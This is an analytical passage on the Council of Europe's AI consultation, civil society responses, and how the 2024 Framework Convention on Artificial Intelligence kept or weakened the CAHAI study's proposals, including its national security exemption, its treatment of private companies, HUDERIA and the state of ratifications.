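On the definition of AI, 48% chose a simple, technologically neutral one, the approach the study had taken. This was slightly less than half, though the analysis calls it "the vast majority". Another 17% wanted no definition, 14% preferred one focused on automated decision-making, and 5% preferred one focused on machine learning.

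Respondents were more divided over bans than over regulation. Fifty-five percent supported banning systems "proven to violate human rights" or to undermine democracy or the rule of law, while 6% opposed a ban and 34% chose "other". This is a modest majority for a question worded so strongly in favour of a ban. One government proposed first making developers fix flawed systems, under growing pressure and penalties, and banning outright only systems whose purpose conflicts with human rights, such as social scoring. Fifty-three percent agreed with prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces, 25% disagreed, and the rest were indifferent or had no opinion.

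Impact assessments were the most popular of the five compliance tools. They were in the preferred combination of 202 respondents, and 79% wanted them in a binding instrument, compared with 69% for audits and 48% each for certification and automated monitoring. Respondents split almost evenly on sandboxes, with 40% wanting them in a binding instrument and 38% in a non-binding one. The support for putting compliance tools in a binding instrument went further than the study, which would have let each state choose.

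Transparency also had broad support. Of the respondents, 88% backed a right to a meaningful explanation, and 82% thought that authorities should always have access to a system's code for external audits. CAHAI had been hesitant about liability, but 60% wanted specific rules on it in the framework, while 9% did not and 30% had no opinion.

These percentages describe the organisations that replied. They can't show what share of European governments or companies held each view, because organisations with strong opinions are more likely to spend 90 minutes on a questionnaire. Each reply also counted equally, whether it came from a ministry or a small charity. The consultation is more useful for learning which arguments organisations made and where those already interested in the subject disagreed.

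Only 16 respondents agreed that self-regulation by companies was sufficient to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. About 50 replies came from businesses, so even if all 16 were businesses, about 34 other businesses did not agree. This fits with Microsoft's and IBM's earlier requests for regulation, though it doesn't show that these businesses wanted a treaty.

There is less evidence on regulatory burden. Only 22 respondents said existing instruments created barriers to developing or using AI. But CAHAI put this question to those who had called existing instruments insufficient, so a company that was content with them and feared new rules had no reason to answer it. Several respondents worried that inconsistent rules could reduce trust in European AI products and make customers less willing to use them.

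The clearest difference between the groups concerned surveillance. In their written answers, civil society groups used the word almost 200 times, public bodies just under 20 times and businesses about ten times. Civil society sent more replies, but this explains little of the gap, because its replies averaged roughly 2.5 mentions each, compared with fewer than 0.3 for each of the other two groups. Word counts are a crude measure, since one long answer can add many mentions, but they suggest that red lines would be harder to agree on than impact assessments.

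In July 2021, CAHAI took note of the results and told its legal and policy groups to take them into account, according to a Council of Europe notice. The results did not bind either group.

### What civil society groups thought

Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, commented on the study within days of its adoption. It was "very happy" that the final text included several of its proposals, and contrasted CAHAI's openness to a convention with other bodies' insistence on ethical guidelines. Its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis had spent four months helping to write the study as a member of the policy group. The comment therefore shows that civil society had some influence on the text, but is not an independent assessment.

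Other groups that responded to the consultation included CDT Europe (2021), the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, which announced its reply in *GPD responds to Council Of Europe consultation on a legal framework for AI* (2021). According to the Council of Europe analysis, many respondents complained that the questionnaire was too rigid, because it offered too few options or allowed only short answers. The secretariat, which prepared the analysis, answered that limiting the options forced people to prioritise.

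The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented a conference of international NGOs in CAHAI, read the results as a mandate. ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) reported "overwhelming support for regulating all AI systems, irrespective of their risk level". This overstates the result, because ECNL misread the question about low impact and high probability as one about low impact and low probability. It also reported that 92% of respondents named the scoring of individuals as one of the greatest risks. The official count was 166 out of 260, or 64%. ECNL's figure matches 166 divided by 180, the highest number on the chart's axis. ECNL also acknowledged that civil society groups had made "significant awareness raising efforts" to encourage replies, which is another reason to treat the percentages with caution.

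ECNL's demands to the EU were stricter than the study's proposals. It wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments, requirements for systems at every level of risk, and a ban without exceptions on systems that violate human rights or undermine democracy. CAHAI had proposed exempting uses that posed no risk and allowing exceptional uses even of technologies subject to a red line.

By December 2021, CAHAI had finished its work with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, and civil society groups were now criticising the states that had shaped it. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, four organisations regretted "many Member States' clear intention to narrow the scope" of a future framework and weaken its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, signed alongside Global Partners Digital,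 the Conference of International NGOs and Homo Digitalis, which had welcomed the study a year earlier. The four praised the Council of Europe for letting some civil society groups participate meaningfully, and asked for the same access to the treaty negotiations.

ECNL republished the statement on 3 December, introducing it with its own judgment that CAHAI's recommendations "fall far short of what is needed". One of its objections, according to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, an article on the website AI-Regulation, was that the paper excluded national security and military uses of AI. Covering military uses was never realistic because they lie outside the Council of Europe's competence, as the consultation analysis had already noted. Excluding national security was a bigger change, because the study had proposed only exceptions that a state would have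 to justify.

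## What the 2024 Framework Convention kept and dropped

A year after the study, CAHAI made a firmer proposal. At its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, it adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which ECNL thought fell far short of what was needed. The study had recommended an "appropriate" framework that could include a treaty. *Possible elements* states that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument". CAHAI now favoured giving some rights directly to individuals alongside duties on states, "where feasible and necessary", and wanted a text that countries outside Europe could join.

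CAHAI excluded national defence but left the negotiators to decide whether the treaty should cover national security, so the paper was less definite on this point than its critics suggested.

The Committee of Ministers took note of the paper and instructed CAI to draft a framework convention, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The study had left open what kind of treaty to negotiate, and a framework convention was the looser option. The ministers also wanted the treaty to be "conducive to innovation".

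### Two years of drafts

CAI's chair proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 30 June 2022. It was in some respects stricter than the study. It applied to both public bodies and companies, and gave people a right to human review of decisions that AI made or substantially informed. It also banned some uses outright, including social scoring that unfairly restricts access to essential services, and public authorities' use of biometric AI to identify people or infer their emotions. The biometric ban had no exceptions and, read literally, would have covered a passport gate that matches a traveller's face to a photograph, so it was unlikely to survive negotiations in that form.

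CAI discussed the draft on 21–23 September 2022 and had until November 2023 to finish it, according to ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The outright bans were gone by 6 January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) only required states to make it possible for their authorities to impose a ban. The right to human review lasted until the first reading. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in line with existing law.

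Civil society groups had trouble following these changes. The first draft was a restricted document until the civil liberties group Statewatch published it. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* reported that the process excluded civil society organisations "at the behest of the USA". The Council of Europe's explanatory report counts 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part as observers. Observers attended the plenary meetings, but potential signatories did the drafting in a closed group, so the two accounts can both be true. Global Partners Digital thought the treaty could "radically drive up protections on human rights". Although it was an official observer, it based its comments in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) only on public documents.

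By 18 December 2023, CAI had finished a second reading but had not settled how to treat private companies and national security. It planned to complete its work by March 2024 so that ministers could adopt the text in May, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and the Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

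### The study and the treaty compared

The table compares the study with the final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) numbers 225 in its treaty series.

| Subject | Study of December 2020 | Treaty of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Broad, including older systems that follow written rules | Systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs | Weakened |
| Principles | Nine, from human dignity to the rule of law | Nearly all of these in general terms, plus safe innovation | Kept |
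| Notice of interacting with AI | A right to know | States "shall seek to ensure" notice, "as appropriate for the context" | Weakened |
| Human review | A right to have a person review an AI-informed decision | No such right in the text | Dropped |
| Remedies | A right to an effective remedy and a meaningful explanation | Remedies where existing obligations require them, information for contesting decisions, and a way to complain | Weakened |
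| Bans and moratoria | Named uses to consider for red lines, with exceptions | Each state assesses whether it needs a ban | Weakened |
| Private companies | States should require companies to comply | States apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" | Weakened |
| National security and defence | Security exceptions that a state must justify | No duty to apply the treaty to national security; defence excluded | Weakened |
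| Impact assessment | One of several tools that a state could make mandatory | States must have measures to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Kept |
| Follow-up bodies | Public oversight of systems that may break the law | Independent national oversight and a conference of the parties | Kept |

The convention kept CAHAI's principles more fully than the rights listed under them. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty is meant to help states apply the human rights they already recognise, not to create new ones. Most articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. Administrative measures, such as guidance and circulars, can also satisfy these duties, according to the report. A government that considers its current law adequate could therefore ratify without passing anything new, which was the main risk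 of choosing a loose treaty.

After trying three other definitions of AI, CAI adopted the one that the OECD had revised on 8 November 2023. A shared definition makes it easier for countries to coordinate their rules. But the explanatory report distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows rules written solely by people. Benefits software of that kind would probably fall outside the treaty because it doesn't infer anything, even though it can wrongly refuse thousands of claims. CAHAI had wanted to cover automated decisions more generally.

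Convention 108+ protects people against solely automated decisions, but that protection may not apply if a human has reviewed the decision, even briefly. Article 14 of the Framework Convention, on remedies, narrows this gap by covering decisions "substantially informed" by AI as well as those that AI makes alone. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the state must have measures to ensure that affected people get enough information to contest the decision.

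Each state that joins the convention decides what counts as a decision "substantially informed" by AI and what counts as a significant effect. A government could treat an official's half-minute glance at a system's output as an independent decision, which would leave the person affected without the convention's safeguards. The explanatory report gives human review as an example of a suitable safeguard and states that reviewers should have the training and authority to do the job, but the report isn't binding.

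Article 16 requires each state to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It doesn't name any such uses, and a state can comply even if it finds none. The article's requirements on risk assessment are stronger than the study's. Every party must have measures that include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use, though states can still limit detailed assessments to certain categories of system.

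The final treaty also dropped protection for whistleblowers, which CAHAI's 2021 paper had recommended. The December 2023 draft still had an article on it, in square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on the text. The first draft referred to "legal liability" for harm, but the treaty refers only to "accountability and responsibility".

Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, can make recommendations but cannot penalise a state or hear complaints from individuals. It has no fixed schedule of meetings. National oversight bodies must be independent and have adequate powers, although the explanatory report allows them to sit within government departments.

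### The dispute over private companies

The draft of 18 December 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023) contained three options for the treaty's scope. The first applied the treaty to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, whoever carried it out. The second applied it to public authorities and anyone acting for them, with states taking only "appropriate steps" on other private bodies. The third covered both the public and private sectors but let states deal with companies "progressively".

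The draft does not name the supporters of each option. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States was leading an effort to exempt private companies and that the European Commission was preparing to resist it.

The final text is closest to the second option. A state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. It must also "address" the risks from other private activity. It must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the main obligations, or by other measures, and it can change the declaration later.

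Suppose a private employer's software rejects a job applicant. If the state has chosen to apply the treaty's main obligations and the system significantly affects human rights, the government must have measures to give the applicant information for contesting the decision. If the state has chosen other measures, it might rely on an industry code, because the Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. The state would still have to meet its existing human rights obligations, but the treaty might add little for the applicant.

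The compromise has some merit. No party can ignore private companies, and each must state its approach publicly and report on it. According to the explanatory report, states that choose other measures are expected to develop their approaches over time. Also, if the United States had refused to sign, the treaty would have left out the home country of many of the largest AI companies.

The study aimed for common rules for companies in every country, but the treaty still allows rules to differ between countries. When the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, who had taken part in the drafting, told Reuters she doubted its obligations could be enforced because they were so broad and full of caveats. She also criticised its lighter treatment of companies and its exemption for national security.

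The Parliamentary Assembly was more positive. It "warmly" welcomed the finished draft and recalled that in 2020 it had asked for an instrument addressed to all stakeholders.

### The dispute over national security

The first draft treated national security much as the study had. It excluded only defence, and it let states restrict certain procedural rights for security reasons if the restrictions were lawful, necessary and proportionate. By December 2023, the draft contained several broader alternatives. Under one, a state would not have to apply the treaty to AI used to protect "essential" national security interests, provided it acted consistently with international law. Another was closer to the study and let a state restrict particular provisions when AI activities were necessary to protect those interests.

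The final wording is broader than either earlier alternative. It exempts activities "related to the protection of" national security interests and no longer requires those interests to be essential. It also changes respect for international law from a condition to an "understanding". The explanatory report nevertheless says that security activities must comply with international law.

The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It applies when police scan faces at a railway station to find a thief, but not when an intelligence service uses the same cameras to look for a foreign agent. The government decides which purpose applies, and the people scanned may never learn what it decided.

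Governments are reluctant to open intelligence work to new oversight, and those bound by the ECHR must already show that surveillance is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The exemption leaves that obligation in place but removes the treaty's duties on documentation, risk assessment and oversight, which could help reveal that an intelligence service had broken the law.

### HUDERIA

The study called for a uniform model for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This became HUDERIA, short for the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment.

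CAHAI outlined the risk assessment process in a 2021 Council of Europe paper. Every system would have an initial review, and only those with clear signs of risk would need a full assessment. The assessors would identify risks, estimate how likely and severe the effects were, establish who was responsible for addressing them, and plan how to reduce them. The more serious the possible harm, the more the assessors would have to involve outsiders, especially people who might be affected. The Alan Turing Institute developed practical tools for this work in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022).

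CAHAI thought the impact assessment model itself should be non-binding. The Council of Europe's first draft would have required states to base their methods on a model in an appendix. At that point, the appendix contained only a title and the words "Under development". The final treaty has no appendix. CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology separately in November 2024, as guidance that states may use or adapt.

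The methodology has four parts. A welfare office planning to buy software, for example, would begin with a context-based risk analysis of how the supplier had designed the system and where the office would use it. It would then consult claimants and others affected. In the risk and impact assessment, it would consider how serious and how likely each possible harm was, how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed. Finally, the office would write a mitigation plan. It would repeat these steps as the system or its use changed.

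HUDERIA gives governments a more usable method than the study's unweighted list of risk factors. But its use is optional, so two countries can still assess the same software differently. They may also differ on whether to count benefits. CAHAI did not design the assessment to weigh good effects against bad ones, and it left any justification for interfering with rights to a later stage. The treaty's explanatory report, however, allows assessments to consider projected benefits to society.

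### Signatures and ratifications

Twenty states and the EU had signed the convention by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen of the states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, are among the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately.

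Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264* (2024) set out the case for signing in June 2024, and the European Commission (2025) then proposed that the EU become a party.

The treaty can take effect no sooner than three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. The first draft required six ratifications, four of them from member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The treaty is not in force as of December 2026, and it could not have taken effect before February 2027 even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after the database's October record.

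Three signatories have made declarations on private companies. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's main obligations to them, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen the lighter option of "other appropriate measures". The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice, so it is not yet clear how many will do the same as Ukraine. Ratification probably changes little for companies in the EU, since they have to follow the AI Act anyway.

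The looser text attracted signatures from outside Europe, but ratification has been slow so far. About two years after each treaty opened for signature, eight states had ratified the more demanding update of Convention 108, while only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the states that ratified the update were already used to the older data protection treaty, but it doesn't support the idea that governments ratify faster when a treaty demands less.

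### How far the study shaped the treaty

The treaty follows the study's basic plan. It covers all sectors, scales duties to risk, states common principles and allows further instruments on particular subjects. Much of this reached the negotiators through CAHAI's 2021 paper, which the Council of Europe's explanatory report cites as the starting point for CAI's mandate. The report also lists texts the negotiators took into account, including the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI, the G7's principles for advanced AI, the Parliamentary Assembly's resolutions of 2020 and the EU AI Act.

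The AI Act's influence is clearer in the treaty's early drafts than in its final text. CAHAI's 2021 paper suggested categories such as "high risk" and "unacceptable risk" and definitions of an AI "provider" and "user", all terms from the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The first two treaty drafts defined providers and users, but those definitions were gone by July 2023. A clause in the final treaty does allow EU members to apply EU rules among themselves.

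Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, and some provisions clearly accommodate them. The first draft allowed no reservations, so a country could not opt out of any provision. The final treaty allows one, for federal countries whose central government cannot impose rules on their states or provinces. The explanatory report says this serves the goal of getting as many countries as possible to join. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the federal government might only have to encourage a state-run welfare office to comply.

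Non-European governments may not be responsible for every weaker provision. The Netherlands and Sweden had doubted the case for a binding treaty in 2020, and CAHAI had warned against too much detail. The published drafts show when each provision changed, but seldom which government asked for the change.
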